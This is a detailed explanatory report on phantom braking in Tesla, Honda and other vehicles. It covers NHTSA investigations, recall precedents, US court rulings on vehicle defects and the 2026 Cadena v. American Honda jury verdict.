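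At 67 mph, a careful driver who leaves two seconds has a gap of 60 metres, and losing 10 of them is harmless. A driver half a second behind has only 15 metres, and ends up 5 metres from the car in front. Both the amount of braking and the follower's attention make a large difference:

| Speed lost | Gap lost if the follower reacts after 1 second | After 1.5 seconds | After 2.5 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
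| 10 mph | 4.5 m | 6.7 m | 11.2 m |
| 15 mph | 6.7 m | 10.1 m | 16.8 m |
| 20 mph | 8.9 m | 13.4 m | 22.4 m |
| 25 mph | 11.2 m | 16.8 m | 27.9 m |

Real drivers don't brake exactly as the car in front does. In the 15 mph example, a following driver who brakes hard, at 6 m/s², loses about 7 metres of the gap, while a truck that brakes at 0.25 g loses about 12.5. The gap also shrinks less if the Tesla's driver quickly presses the accelerator, as most of those who complained did.

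These figures largely support NHTSA's view of the typical event. A crash requires either a follower who is both close and slow to react, or braking well above the typical range. Some owners did report harder braking. FenderBender quotes one whose Model Y fell from 80 to 69 mph in less than a second, which is at least 0.5 g. Marlin Myers of Pennsylvania told The Philadelphia Inquirer that his car had lurched from around 70 to 40 mph. A follower who takes 1.5 seconds to react to a 30 mph drop ends up 20 metres closer, and would hit the car if the gap had been 15 metres. Both owners were estimating, and Tesla's measurements could have confirmed or corrected their figures.

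The absence of crashes is good evidence too. If one reported event in 8,600 had led to a crash, the chance of finding none among 25,900 would be about 5%. This assumes each report describes a separate event, so the evidence is weaker if many describe the same one. People are also more likely to report a crash than a fright, so it is less likely that many crashes went unreported.

The zeros still depend on someone linking a crash to the braking and reporting it. A driver hit from behind may tell only an insurer. If the following driver swerves and hits something else, the Tesla's owner may not know. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in 2022 that the complaints included at least one injury, but NHTSA listed none when it opened or closed the case. The newspaper's analysis covered more models, which may explain the difference.

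A complete stop is far more dangerous than a brief slowing, because the driver behind has to stop too. TechRadar's *Tesla telemetry reportedly reveals that Autopilot was active during two fatal crashes* describes two cars that stopped completely on freeways before the impacts. These crashes are a reason not to extend the finding that losing 15 mph poses little hazard to every kind of needless braking. They don't contradict NHTSA's table, because the cars may not have been among the models and years under investigation, and a car can stop for reasons other than a false detection.

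### Why the reports fell

The fall in reports is NHTSA's other main argument, and it is less convincing than the absence of crashes. The number of reports depends on how often the cars brake needlessly, but also on how many owners use the system and how many of them bother to report it. NHTSA's cumulative totals show how abruptly complaints came and went:

| Date | Complaints to NHTSA so far | Average per week since the previous date |
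|---|---|---|
| End of 2021 | 99 | |
| February 16, 2022 | 314 | 32 |
| May 4, 2022 | 758 | 40 |
| June 29, 2026 | 1,182 | 2 |

The averages are approximate because NHTSA changed its definition of the defect. Even so, NHTSA had received almost two-thirds of the complaints by May 2022, less than three months after it opened the case.

Publicity clearly drove much of the rise in complaints, which increased about fifteenfold after the Post's article, far too quickly for the cars themselves to have changed that much. NHTSA acknowledged that complaints had coincided with the October 2021 recall, the opening of its investigation and media coverage. Publicity does not make a complaint false. Many owners probably learned that other people had the same problem and that a federal agency would take their report. But complaints can fall just as sharply when attention fades.

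The Post counted 34 complaints over 22 months, or about 19 a year, the same as the number of incidents NHTSA recorded for 2025. Far fewer of these cars were on the road in the earlier period, so the rate per car has probably fallen. It is less clear that this is an improvement on the cars with radar, which made up most of the Teslas in the earlier count.

**Most reports never reached NHTSA.** Tesla had about 22 times as many as the agency. NHTSA's summary lists no field reports from the quarterly early warning system, so the agency apparently learned the scale of the problem by asking Tesla directly. The outside analyses of NHTSA's database relied on a small, self-selected part of the evidence.

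Internal emails released with NHTSA's *ODI-11589345* (2024) show how easily a complaint can fail to reach the agency's database. In May 2024, the owner of a 2023 Model Y wrote to NHTSA's press office about phantom braking. An employee passed the message on, unsure whether the agency could do anything, and suggested that "if he wants to fill out a VOQ, he might be satisfied". The message became a numbered complaint within a week, but only because several people forwarded it.

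The same owner had first tried a Tesla service centre. He said staff there told him that phantom braking was a known characteristic of Full Self-Driving, which his car did not have, and that a future update would address it. Owners who hear that the braking is normal have less reason to report it again. The investigation also did not cover his car, which was a year too new, although the case was still open when he wrote.

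Some owners stopped using the system. Myers gave up cruise control on his monthly drives to Philadelphia after about eight incidents. The owner in *NHTSA Complaint #11471539* switched it off after three incidents on one trip, then drove six hours home the next day without it. Neither driver could have another incident to report while the system was off, so an analyst couldn't tell from the number of reports alone whether Tesla had fixed the fault or owners had stopped using the system.

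Complaints averaged 40 a week in the spring of 2022, and incidents fell to less than one a week in 2024, a drop of about 98%. Disuse alone is very unlikely to explain the whole decline, because 98% of owners would have had to stop using cruise control. However, if half had stopped and the rest were 25 times less likely to report an event, the numbers would fall by 98% with no change in the software. That assumption is extreme, but not absurd given the effect of a single newspaper article.

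Tesla's updates probably reduced the problem, since the company designed them to do so and complaint counts have stayed low for years. But complaints stayed high for weeks after the March update, and nobody can tell from the counts how much of the later fall was due to the software. Comparing needless braking per thousand miles before and after each update would answer that question. NHTSA had asked for the mileage and for the software version in each incident, but its closing summary doesn't include this comparison.

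### Newer cars and newer software

The falling count covers only cars from 2021 and 2022, and owners of newer Teslas have continued to complain. *2026 TESLA MODEL Y Forward Collision Avoidance Problems*, a page that republishes owners' complaints, lists 52 about that model. Many describe other faults, including cars that ran red lights or hit something, and at least four entries appear twice. The total therefore doesn't measure phantom braking, but the individual accounts are informative.

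In November 2025, one owner drove about 400 miles between San Luis Obispo and Los Angeles using Tesla's traffic-aware cruise control. The car braked hard on a clear road at least six times, or about once an hour at highway speed, and the owner had to press the accelerator each time. In December, another owner reported that their car braked for no reason at the same places on the highway, and that Tesla had declined to work on it.

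vindecoder.site's *NHTSA ODI #11673710* (2025) reproduces a complaint about a 2026 Model Y that fell from 75 to 50 mph in two seconds, or about 0.57 g. The owner could reproduce the braking on several roads. By the calculation above, a follower who reacted after 1.5 seconds would lose almost 17 metres.

Other complaints fall outside NHTSA's final definition of the defect because they involve emergency braking or occurred with cruise and Autopilot off. In vindecoder.site's *NHTSA ODI #11669845* (2025), a 2026 Model Y one day out of the showroom braked from about 40 mph to a stop, although the driver was using neither Autopilot nor Full Self-Driving. The owner of another 2026 Model Y reported an abrupt emergency stop on an empty residential street at night, and said Tesla had reviewed the car's data and confirmed that AEB activated while Full Self-Driving version 14.2.1 was in use.

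Reviewers also noticed sudden braking in that generation of the software. Electrek's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v14 disappoints with hallucinations, brake stabbing, and speeding* listed "brake stabbing" among the new version's faults. The term describes repeated jabs at the brakes, so this may be a different fault from the long slowdowns of 2022.

These accounts include at least seven separate complaints of needless braking in the 2026 Model Y between late June and the end of 2025. NHTSA recorded 19 incidents in all of 2025 among the 695,000 cars in its investigation. It has not verified the seven complaints, and without the number of cars or miles driven, they do not show that the new model is worse than the old ones. Still, they make a low count for older cars poor evidence that Tesla has solved the problem. In 2024, NHTSA asked for data on newer cars, from 2023 and 2024, but its closing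 summary contains no results for them.

Not all of the newer complaints call for less braking, either. One owner objected that Full Self-Driving followed other cars too closely and no longer let the driver choose a longer gap. Another, whose car had slammed on its brakes on an empty freeway, asked for ordinary cruise control that holds a set speed regardless of traffic. The owner wrote that Tesla offered no such setting and that the only apparent alternative was to pay $8,000 for Full Self-Driving.

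## When needless braking led to a recall

NHTSA counted 25,900 reports in its Tesla investigation and closed it without a recall. In 2015, after only two reports, Honda recalled 19,502 Acuras for braking at false obstacles. The number of complaints doesn't decide whether there is a recall, partly because of how American courts have interpreted two terms in the Safety Act of 1966, "defect" and "unreasonable risk".

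### Broken wheels and foreseeable misuse

The Act says that a defect includes any defect in a vehicle's performance, which is circular. The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, clarified the term in a series of disputes between the government and General Motors (GM). One of these, *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation* (1975), concerned an optional wheel on about 200,000 pickup trucks. In sworn statements, 160 owners reported 436 broken wheels. A statistician for the government estimated that the total would have reached 1,503 if the government had contacted every owner known to have reported a failure.

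GM blamed owners for overloading their trucks, often with heavy campers, and wanted to count only failures on trucks loaded within the limits in the manual. The government argued that a large number of failures proved a defect, whatever had caused them. The court rejected both positions and held that a vehicle has a defect if it has a significant number of failures in normal operation. Normal operation includes foreseeable misuse, such as some overloading, but failures from ordinary wear do not count.

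Any number of failures that is more than trivial may count as "significant", depending on how often comparable parts fail and how much safety depends on the part. The 1,503 projected failures amounted to less than 0.2% of the 810,000 wheels GM had installed. The government did not have to explain why the wheels broke. GM could still defend itself by proving gross abuse that nobody could have foreseen, and the court sent the case back so that GM could try to prove it.

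This reasoning favours drivers who complain of phantom braking. The court wrote that Congress cared about the "myriad conditions of use experienced by the public" rather than results from a proving ground. A car that passes both federal false-activation tests could therefore still have a defect if it brakes for bridges. An owner who sets the cruise control on a clear highway is using the car as the manufacturer intended.

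### When a risk is unreasonable

The government must also show that the defect creates an unreasonable risk. The D.C. Circuit's *United States v. General Motors Corporation* (1977) concerned the pitman arm, a steering part, in Cadillacs from 1959 and 1960. GM accepted that the part was defective but argued that it broke only in slow, tight manoeuvres such as parking. One of GM's experts predicted that the roughly 40,000 affected cars still on the road would cause one serious injury and one lesser injury, with less than a 1% chance of a death.

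The court ruled for the government anyway. GM had sold six times as many replacement arms for these cars as for those of adjacent model years, some arms had broken while people were driving, and when an arm breaks, the driver loses control of the car. The court held that these facts established an unreasonable risk, although GM pointed out that nobody had reported a death or an injury.

Judge Harold Leventhal, who had written the wheels opinion, dissented in part because he thought GM should have a chance to show that the failures were harmless. He distinguished the occasional "lemon", which he considered an ordinary risk of driving, from a systematic defect in a class of cars. He also objected to GM's reliance on a lack of complaints, since the company could have asked its dealers and customers what had happened. This objection applies less to NHTSA's finding of no crashes in the Tesla case,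 because the agency had obtained Tesla's records as well as owners' complaints.

A false emergency stop in fast traffic is somewhat like a broken pitman arm, because it suddenly takes control of the car's speed away from the driver. The typical Tesla event is milder because the driver can quickly recover the lost speed. The court in the wheels case called for a "commonsense" balance between safety and cost, and that approach could easily lead to different results for the two kinds of braking.

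### Four thousand complaints that did not prove a defect

The closest precedent for phantom braking is the D.C. Circuit's *United States v. General Motors Corporation* (1988), which the government lost. Drivers of GM's 1980 X-cars, a family of compact models, complained that the rear wheels locked during braking and the car then spun. Any car's wheels will lock if the driver brakes hard enough on a slippery road. The alleged defect depended partly on drivers' expectations, because NHTSA claimed that these wheels locked prematurely, meaning sooner than a driver would expect given the pedal pressure and road conditions.

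NHTSA said it had more than 4,000 probable cases. Twelve drivers testified in court that they had experienced such skids more than once, and never in any other car. GM's own test drivers had reported premature lock-ups in 1978, before the model went on sale. But when GM and NHTSA tested 302 X-cars and 528 comparable cars, they found nothing unusual about the X-cars' brakes. None of the tests reproduced the skids drivers had described.

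Publicity further weakened the complaints as evidence. NHTSA had given television networks a film of an X-car spinning out of control, and an estimated 53 million people saw it. GM and NHTSA received more reports in the next two weeks than in the previous three and a half years. Before the broadcast, they had received only 124 complaints about the 611,651 cars still at issue, or about one for every 4,900. The early Tesla rate was similar, at about one complaint for every 4,200 cars by the end of 2021, although Tesla owners had been driving their cars for much less time.

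The court held that the government had to prove that the cars had failed, not only that customers had complained. Skids can result from worn tyres, a sloping road or the driver's own steering, and the court didn't think drivers could reliably tell these causes apart. It accepted that complaints alone might sometimes be enough in other cases. The government never has to supply an engineering explanation, although a judge may consider the lack of one.

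Phantom braking is easier to prove in some ways. The car applies the brakes itself, whereas an X-car skidded only after its driver had pressed the brake. Drivers are also better at judging whether a road is empty than whether a wheel has locked half a second too soon. And modern cars can record what happened, as in the 148 Tesla clips of false slowdowns.

But the court also required NHTSA to show that the skids would not have happened without a defect. A carmaker could argue that every emergency braking system sometimes brakes needlessly, even when it works as designed, and could test its cars against competitors' models, as GM did. To answer that defence, NHTSA would probably need rates of false braking per mile for the car and competing models.

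This difficulty had arisen before the X-car ruling. NHTSA received more than 23,000 reports of Ford automatic transmissions slipping from park into reverse, and settled without a recall. The D.C. Circuit upheld the settlement, partly because the driver's actions seemed to play a critical part in the malfunctions.

Losing in court can also affect other investigations. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed 25 safety defect investigations that NHTSA had closed. NHTSA closed 21 because it judged the risks too small to pursue, one because it had lost a federal appeal, and three because they resembled the case it had lost.

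### Three recalls for faults in software

In each of the following recalls, the manufacturer found a specific fault and NHTSA did not have to go to court.

**Acura, 2015.** Honda's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 15V-301* (2015), a form manufacturers must file with NHTSA, dates the first complaint to November 2013. A car in Japan braked with nothing ahead, and another vehicle hit it from behind. Honda's engineers found no fault in the returned parts and could not reproduce the braking in 94 test drives. A second complaint arrived from Japan in June 2014.

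Honda reproduced the fault that October and identified the cause in November. The car could brake when travelling beside an iron fence while a vehicle in front accelerated. Honda attributed this to an incorrectly recognised target and to what it called "short-distance combining processing". The name suggests that the software merged the radar echoes from the vehicle and the fence, but Honda did not explain the step further. Acura (2015), Honda's luxury brand, told the public that the radar system could wrongly predict a collision when the vehicle ahead was near a metal guardrail or fence.

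The 94 uneventful drives were weak evidence that nothing was wrong. If the fault had appeared in one drive in 100, testers would have had about a 39% chance of missing it. If Honda had stopped there, the complaint would have resembled those about the X-cars, with a driver's account and no fault to explain it. Instead, Honda recalled the cars in May 2015, although it had received no warranty claims or injury reports in the United States. Dealers updated the software for free, and owners could switch off the emergency braking while they waited.

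In 2019, Mazda recalled the Mazda3 because a programming error could make the car detect an obstacle that wasn't there and brake to a stop. According to Mazda's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 19V-907* (2019), the first two reports came from Canada in May and June. Mazda could not find the cause of the first incident because the owner had kept driving and the car had overwritten its stored data. Mazda found the programming errors in August by examining parts from other cars.

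Mazda put improved software into new cars in October and recalled 35,390 existing ones in December. It knew of no injuries. Dealers reprogrammed the braking software, and some early cars also needed new or reprogrammed instrument displays because the steps for temporarily turning the system off had changed.

Mazda estimated that 1% of its recalled cars had the defect, while Honda had estimated 100% for its own recall. The companies may have interpreted "defect" differently, since a programming error can be present in every car that runs the software even if only a few will ever brake because of it.

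The recall that preceded the surge in Tesla complaints began with software released on October 23, 2021, to drivers testing Full Self-Driving. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021) traces the false braking to a loss of communication between two computer chips. One chip could be in a low-power state while the car was parked. When the car woke up, the neural networks interpreting its camera images could run less consistently and output negative velocities for other vehicles.

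An error of that kind can easily make the software predict an imminent crash. Suppose a Tesla is travelling at 30 metres per second, 40 metres behind a car moving at the same speed, so the gap isn't closing. If the software calculates that the car ahead is moving backwards at 5 metres per second, it will predict a collision in 1.1 seconds.

Customers began reporting false warnings and braking on Sunday morning. Within hours, Tesla stopped the release from reaching more cars. On those that already had it, the company restored older software or temporarily disabled collision warnings and automatic emergency braking. Engineers reproduced the fault by Sunday evening and sent out a correction on Monday, and Tesla decided on a recall on Tuesday. It had received 39 reports that were or might have been related to the fault, and knew of no crashes. All 11,728 cars had the correction or a later version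 by November 12.

Tesla had already repaired the cars when it notified their owners, but this was still a recall. In a letter quoted by InsideEVs, NHTSA had recently told Tesla that the method of repair doesn't matter, and that a manufacturer must file a recall notice whenever an over-the-air update addresses a defect that poses an unreasonable risk. Tesla's updates of early 2022 for unexpected slowing were also software fixes, but they did not lead to a recall.

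### Crashes in the Nissan Rogue

Nissan tried to fix needless braking in the Rogue without calling it a safety defect. In its *Petition for Defect Investigation* (2019), the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, cited 87 complaints that emergency braking had activated in 2017 and 2018 Rogues with no obstacle ahead. The Center argued that Nissan was treating a safety problem as a performance update.

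NHTSA granted the petition and opened an investigation that September. NHTSA's *False Automatic Emergency Braking* (2019) lists 843 complaints, 14 crashes or fires and five injuries among an estimated 553,860 cars. Two weeks earlier, Nissan's *Automatic Emergency Braking (AEB) Voluntary Service Campaign* (2019) had told dealers to reprogram the radar and driver-assistance software to reduce false braking in certain driving environments. Nissan was upgrading an existing "customer service initiative" and described the work as an improvement to how the system functioned.

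The Rogue's record was far worse than that of the Teslas in the closed investigation. Nissan and NHTSA knew of about one crash or fire for every 60 complaints. At that ratio, the 25,900 Tesla reports would have included about 430 crashes or fires, but they included none. The Rogue complaints concerned emergency braking, while most of the Tesla complaints concerned a partial loss of speed. This difference in braking force is a more likely explanation than the greater tendency of people who have crashed to complain, which applies to both makes.

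Hard braking may also injure people without a collision. NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2024) covers 156,376 Volkswagen Atlas SUVs from 2018 and 2019. The agency reviewed 264 reports. Eight alleged an injury and two involved a crash, so at least six of the alleged injuries occurred without a crash. NHTSA closed this preliminary evaluation in December 2024 because it was moving the 2019 model to an engineering analysis.

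### When the car has no driver

A passenger in a driverless taxi can't press the accelerator when the car brakes for no reason. The taxi also has no owner at the wheel to complain to NHTSA, so the agency relies much more on mandatory crash reports. Driverless cars may appear more dangerous than Teslas partly because regulators hear only about their worst events.

GM Authority's *NHTSA Closes Investigation Regarding Cruise AV Hard Braking Issues* (2024) describes the investigation that NHTSA opened in December 2022 into Cruise, GM's driverless-car subsidiary. The agency was concerned about cars braking hard or stopping and blocking traffic. It had reports of three crashes in which another road user hit a Cruise car from behind after it braked hard. NHTSA also collected information from five other operators of automated vehicles, a comparison somewhat like the one that had favoured GM in the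 X-car trial.

NHTSA found that the risk from the stopped cars depended heavily on where they stood and whether other drivers could see them, for instance because their hazard lights were on. It closed the case in August 2024, after Cruise agreed to recall about 1,200 cars over hard braking and update their software.

Zoox, a driverless-taxi company owned by Amazon, had a similar problem. NHTSA began investigating in May 2024 after two motorcyclists ran into the back of Zoox cars that had braked suddenly. Zoox recalled 258 vehicles in 2025 and updated their software. The cars in the crashes were Toyota Highlanders with a safety driver who could in theory have intervened, but an override as slow as those in the Volkswagen simulator would usually come too late to help a rider close behind.

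A motorcyclist has little time to react when the car ahead brakes to a full stop. If the car is travelling at 30 mph and the rider reacts after 1.5 seconds, then brakes just as hard, the rider loses 20 metres of the gap. A two-second gap at that speed is 27 metres, which is enough to stop safely, but a rider one second behind has only about 13 metres and hits the car.

Here the braking violates the expectation of the rider behind, who assumes that the vehicle ahead won't brake hard on a clear road. NHTSA pursued the braking as a possible defect even though a rider who hits the car may have been following too closely. That fits the wheels ruling, because following too closely is about as foreseeable as overloading a truck.

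### What separates a recall from a closed case?

| Case | Vehicles | Reports | Crashes | Type of braking | Cause made public | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acura, 2015 | 19,502 | 2 | 1, in Japan | Emergency | Misjudged target near metal fence | Recall |
| Nissan Rogue, 2019 | 553,860 | 843 | 14, including any fires | Emergency | Certain driving environments | Service campaign and NHTSA investigation |
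| Mazda3, 2019 | 35,390 | Several | None mentioned | Emergency | Programming error | Recall |
| Tesla beta release, 2021 | 11,728 | 39 | 0 | Emergency | Loss of communication between chips | Recall |
| Cruise, 2024 | About 1,200 | Crash reports | At least 3 | Hard | Driving software | Recall |
| Volkswagen Atlas, 2024 | 156,376 | 264 | 2 | Emergency | None | Engineering analysis |
| Zoox, 2025 | 258 | Crash reports | 2 | Hard | Driving software | Recall |
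| Tesla Model 3 and Y, 2026 | 695,000 | 25,900 | 0 | Mostly partial slowing | None | Closed |

Injuries don't reliably predict whether needless braking leads to a recall. Mazda and Tesla recalled cars without knowing of any injuries, while Nissan ran a service campaign rather than a recall after several. Crashes may matter more for driverless cars, if only because NHTSA rarely learns of their needless braking any other way.

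A specific fault is a much better predictor of a recall. Honda, Mazda and Tesla each recalled cars soon after tracing the braking to a software error. The five-day deadline for reporting a known safety defect encourages this, because a company can't easily claim ignorance once an engineer has explained in writing why a car brakes for a fence. A manufacturer that knows the fault can also identify the affected cars and test whether the repair works.

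This is partly circular, because a company that files a recall has to describe the defect. Nissan and Tesla also knew enough about their systems to send out software changes without declaring a recall. A manufacturer can know how to reduce needless braking without deciding that the braking is a safety defect.

The force of the braking also fits the results fairly well. All five recalls involved emergency or hard braking, while the one case that NHTSA closed without a recall or further investigation involved mostly milder slowing. Drivers could also override the car most easily in that case, so the effects of force and control can't be separated. Being able to switch a system off seems to matter less, since Acura owners could do that and Honda still recalled their cars.

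The two Tesla cases come close to a controlled comparison. In both, Tesla knew of no crashes and sent out software updates. It recalled the cars with the communication fault after 39 reports, but not the cars with thousands of reports of unexpected slowing. However, the recalled case involved both emergency braking and an obvious bug, and either could explain why only those cars were recalled.

The Acura and the Rogue are more alike, because both applied emergency braking for obstacles that weren't there, and both makers responded with new software. Honda declared a safety defect, while Nissan began a service campaign, which suggests that whether there is a recall depends largely on how the manufacturer classifies the problem. NHTSA can challenge that decision, but after the X-car case it would want a fault it could reproduce or a failure rate clearly higher than other cars'. The manufacturer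 usually holds most of the data needed to show either.

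## Honda's defence of normal operation, and what courts let buyers expect

Honda recalled 19,502 Acuras in 2015 after two reports of needless braking. It has since received far more complaints about its CR-V and Accord, but has suggested that some of those owners misunderstood the system. NHTSA has investigated the complaints, and in 2026 a federal jury considered whether Honda owed the buyers anything.

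### Two investigations of Honda's emergency braking

Honda calls its automatic emergency braking (AEB) the Collision Mitigation Braking System. NHTSA began a preliminary evaluation of the system in 2017–2019 CR-Vs and 2018–2019 Accords on February 21, 2022, five days after opening the Tesla case. Owners reported sudden braking with no apparent obstruction ahead, according to *Forward Collision Avoidance*, a copy of the agency's summary. In April 2024 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis and added newer cars. This raised the total from about 1.7 million vehicles to more than 3 million, according to CBT News' *NHTSA investigates over 3 million Honda vehicles after 47 crashes reported*.

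NHTSA opened a second case, on the Insight and the Passport, in March 2024 after reviewing owner complaints and field reports from its early warning system. It upgraded the case in January 2025. The figures below, except for the size of the larger group, come from the documents that opened the two engineering analyses.

| | CR-V and Accord | Insight and Passport |
|---|---|---|
| Model years | 2017–2022 CR-V, 2018–2022 Accord | 2019–2022 Insight, 2019–2023 Passport |
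| Vehicles | More than 3 million | 295,125 |
| Complaints to NHTSA | 1,294 | 106 |
| Reports from all sources | Not public | 475 |
| Alleged crashes | 47 | 3 |
| Alleged injury incidents | 93 | 2 or 3 |

For the Insight and Passport, NHTSA mentions two injury reports in its text, but its table lists three incidents in which eight people were hurt. All these crashes and injuries are alleged, and they may be related to the braking.

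Even so, Honda's record looks much worse than Tesla's. Of the 1,294 complaints about the CR-V and Accord, NHTSA counted 31 that alleged a crash. At that rate, about 28 of the 1,182 complaints in the closed Tesla investigation would have alleged one, but none did. As with the Nissan Rogue, the force of emergency braking may explain the difference. Honda's injury incidents also outnumber its crashes by 46, so at least 46 reported incidents involved an injury without a collision.

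The CR-V and Accord case still seems to be open. Gear Crushers' *Honda Sued Over 'Phantom Braking' in CR-V and Accord* described it as ongoing shortly before the trial in March 2026, and no closure has come to light since. NHTSA's usual 18-month target for an engineering analysis passed in October 2025. It is less clear whether the Insight and Passport case, which had a target date of July 2026, is still open.

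### What "normal" can mean

In both cases, Honda told NHTSA in similar terms that some customers possibly had an inadequate understanding of the system and its limitations. But NHTSA noted that many owners said Honda dealers had been unable to reproduce the braking or had told them it was normal.

Honda may well be right about some complaints. A driver who did not notice a pedestrian step off the kerb and back could report a justified stop as phantom braking. But if a car brakes for bridges, an owner who knows this from the manual still has to drive under them, and the car will still brake.

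If a dealer can't reproduce the braking, that proves as little as the 94 uneventful test drives before the Acura recall. A technician who drives for 20 minutes has about a 1 in 84 chance of encountering a fault that occurs once every 28 hours.

A dealer who calls the braking normal, by contrast, accepts that it happens. "Normal" can mean that the software did what Honda programmed it to do, which a technician may be able to check. It can also mean that the owner ought to put up with the braking. A scan for fault codes can't settle that, because it depends on what the buyer was entitled to.

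Honda's engineers had set a much stricter standard. Their specification for the company's driver-assistance package stated that "any false positives are considered unacceptable", according to the US District Court for the Central District of California's *Kathleen A. Cadena, et al. v. American Honda Motor Co., Inc* (2024). Roland Hoover, the owners' technical expert and a former chassis engineer for Hyundai and Kia, supplied the quotation. The judge also referred to internal Honda documents when discussing whether the system had "insufficient toughness against misrecognition of objects".

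Someone at Honda, then, had specified the preference for no needless braking. But a system with imperfect sensors cannot meet a requirement of zero needless braking unless it also ignores many real hazards. The requirement does not specify how many real hazards the system may miss to avoid a false stop, so engineers still have to choose a threshold on some other basis. Honda may have treated zero as a goal rather than a limit. Either way, that wording is hard to reconcile with telling owners that the braking is normal.

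### What the law lets a buyer expect

Few buyers ask a dealer to promise that the car will not brake on an empty road, but American law can still protect that expectation. The rules depend on whether someone was injured or only overpaid.

A buyer who has lost money can rely on the **implied warranty of merchantability**, a promise that the law adds to a merchant's sale even if nobody mentions it. The goods must be fit for their ordinary purpose and of a quality that the trade would accept. In *Isip v. Mercedes-Benz USA* (2007), a California appeals court rejected the idea that a car meets this standard merely because it gets its owner from one place to another. The car in that case had smelled, lurched, clanked and smoked over a long period. A car that regularly brakes hard for shadows could fail the standard for similar reasons, although one needless stop a month is a much milder fault.

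Comparing a car with others in the trade can also work against the buyer. In a 2026 case against the carmaker FCA, jurors found that a woman had not proved her vehicle fell short of the quality generally acceptable in the automotive trade, Exlitem reports. If every manufacturer's AEB sometimes brakes without cause, a car that does so about as often as the others may be merchantable, even if drivers dislike it.

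People injured by a product can use the **consumer expectations test** to argue that its design was defective. Under this test, which the California Supreme Court set out in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a design is defective if the product does not perform as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect when someone uses it in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), the same court restricted the test to products whose users can form such expectations from everyday experience. Drivers know that a car should not explode while idling at a stop light, but they don't know how a wheel assembly should behave in a particular kind of collision.

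A court could reasonably apply the test to some cases of phantom braking and not others. Jurors do not need an engineer to tell them that a car should not stop dead on an empty motorway. But if a car brakes for a vehicle that is turning off the road ahead, they may need an expert to explain how early software can predict that the vehicle will leave the lane.

The choice of test also affects what jurors hear. Daily Journal's *Honda's win in personal injury case shows limits of consumer expectation test* (2024) describes a suit over the driver's seat of a CR-V that another car struck from behind at high speed. Honda's lawyer, James Yukevich, said that under a 2014 appeals ruling a carmaker could not tell the jury that its vehicle had passed the federal safety standard. On that reading, a manufacturer accused of phantom braking might be unable to mention the steel-plate test. Honda still won,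 so jurors don't automatically side with an injured driver when expectations are the only standard.

*Barker* also created a second test that **weighs risk against benefit**. Once injured people show that the design caused their injuries, the manufacturer has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Jurors can consider how serious and likely the danger is, whether a safer design was feasible, and what its cost and drawbacks would have been.

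AEB seems to do very well on this test, since it prevents about half of crashes into the vehicle ahead. But jurors also have to compare it with other feasible versions of AEB. Suppose a group of cars without AEB would have 100 such crashes a year. The table shows three possible versions of the software, with invented numbers:

| Software | Crashes prevented | Crashes caused by needless braking | Total crashes |
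|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Version A | 50 | 5 | 55 |
| Version B | 49 | 1 | 52 |
| Version C | 40 | 1 | 61 |

Version A is far better than no AEB, but worse than version B. If version B was feasible at a similar cost, the general benefits of AEB do not justify the extra false braking in version A. If version C was the only alternative, version A is the better design. Choosing between them requires knowing the rates of both kinds of error.

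Manufacturers also face complaints that their vehicles lack automatic braking. After a Freightliner truck struck a man walking across a truck-stop car park, the plaintiffs argued that the truck should have had automatic emergency braking (AEB) for pedestrians. A jury in Washington State decided for the manufacturer in May 2026, according to Shook (2026), the law firm that defended it.

### The trial in Cadena v. American Honda

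The CR-V and Accord owners did not sue over injuries. They argued that they had paid too much for their cars because Honda had not told them the cars could brake hard when no collision was imminent. The case began in 2018 and included six large class actions. By trial, it concerned only emergency braking in 2017–2019 CR-Vs and 2018–2020 Accords.

In June 2024 Judge Michael Fitzgerald let most of the claims proceed on behalf of classes of buyers. Honda objected that customers had no common definition of "hard braking" and could not tell whether a particular stop was necessary. Similar doubts about drivers' testimony helped GM win the X-car case. But Fitzgerald was deciding only whether one trial could resolve the buyers' claims together, and he left it to a jury to decide how much the complaints proved. He reasoned that a software fault would affect every car with the system, so a buyer who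 had never experienced the braking could still represent the others.

Honda also pointed to the owner's manual, which warned that the system could misrecognise objects and brake unexpectedly. The district court answered that disclosing a system's limits is not the same as disclosing a defect. A warning can still matter in court. Field (2025), in *Honda Must Face Lawsuit Over Alleged Brake Defects*, reports that a judge in a later case about Honda's emergency braking let some claims continue because drivers who had leased their cars did not have full access to the manual.

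#### Putting a price on needless braking

To calculate the buyers' losses, their experts designed a conjoint survey, in which people repeatedly choose between products with different features and prices. If people are equally willing to buy a car for $28,000 without a warning about false braking or for $27,000 with the warning, then knowing about the braking reduces the car's value to them by $1,000. The method can estimate the dollar value of a preference that buyers would never think to mention in a showroom.

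The experts had not yet run the survey when Fitzgerald approved the method. Honda reasonably objected that the survey would exaggerate how much attention buyers give such a warning, and that dealers might not have lowered their prices. The answers would also depend heavily on the wording, because a car that "may brake unexpectedly" could do so every day or once in ten years. Fitzgerald decided that Honda could raise its objections at trial.

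#### An imperfect system and a defective one

The trial lasted two weeks and involved claims covering more than 100,000 drivers. In closing arguments on March 27, 2026, Honda's lawyer told the jury that the system was not "perfect" but was not defective by industry standards (Varona, 2026, *Honda System Not 'Perfect,' But Also Not Defective, Jury Told*).

Honda was right that imperfection alone is not a defect. But that argument applies equally to a car that brakes needlessly once in its lifetime and one that does so every morning. To judge where the Hondas fall between these extremes, jurors would need to know how often the cars brake needlessly, and preferably how often comparable cars do.

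The jury gave its verdict on March 31. According to Shook (2026), which defended Honda, the jurors rejected the California buyers' implied warranty claim and the New York buyers' claim under that state's General Business Law. They deadlocked on a claim under California's Consumers Legal Remedies Act, which prohibits deceptive practices in consumer sales. Daily Journal's *Jury delivers partial verdict for Honda in braking defect class action* (2026) describes the rejected claims as contract claims but also reports that the jury left the California consumer claim undecided.

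Some coverage missed the deadlock. The Miami Herald, for example, reported that the jury had exonerated Honda. A federal civil jury must be unanimous unless the parties agree otherwise, so a deadlock could mean one dissenting juror or an even split.

The two California claims involved different issues, which may explain why the jury could agree on only one of them. A juror could believe that the cars were fit to drive and still think Honda should have told buyers more about the braking. However, the jury rejected the claim under the New York law, which also deals with deceptive practices. Jurors don't have to give reasons, so this explanation is still a guess.

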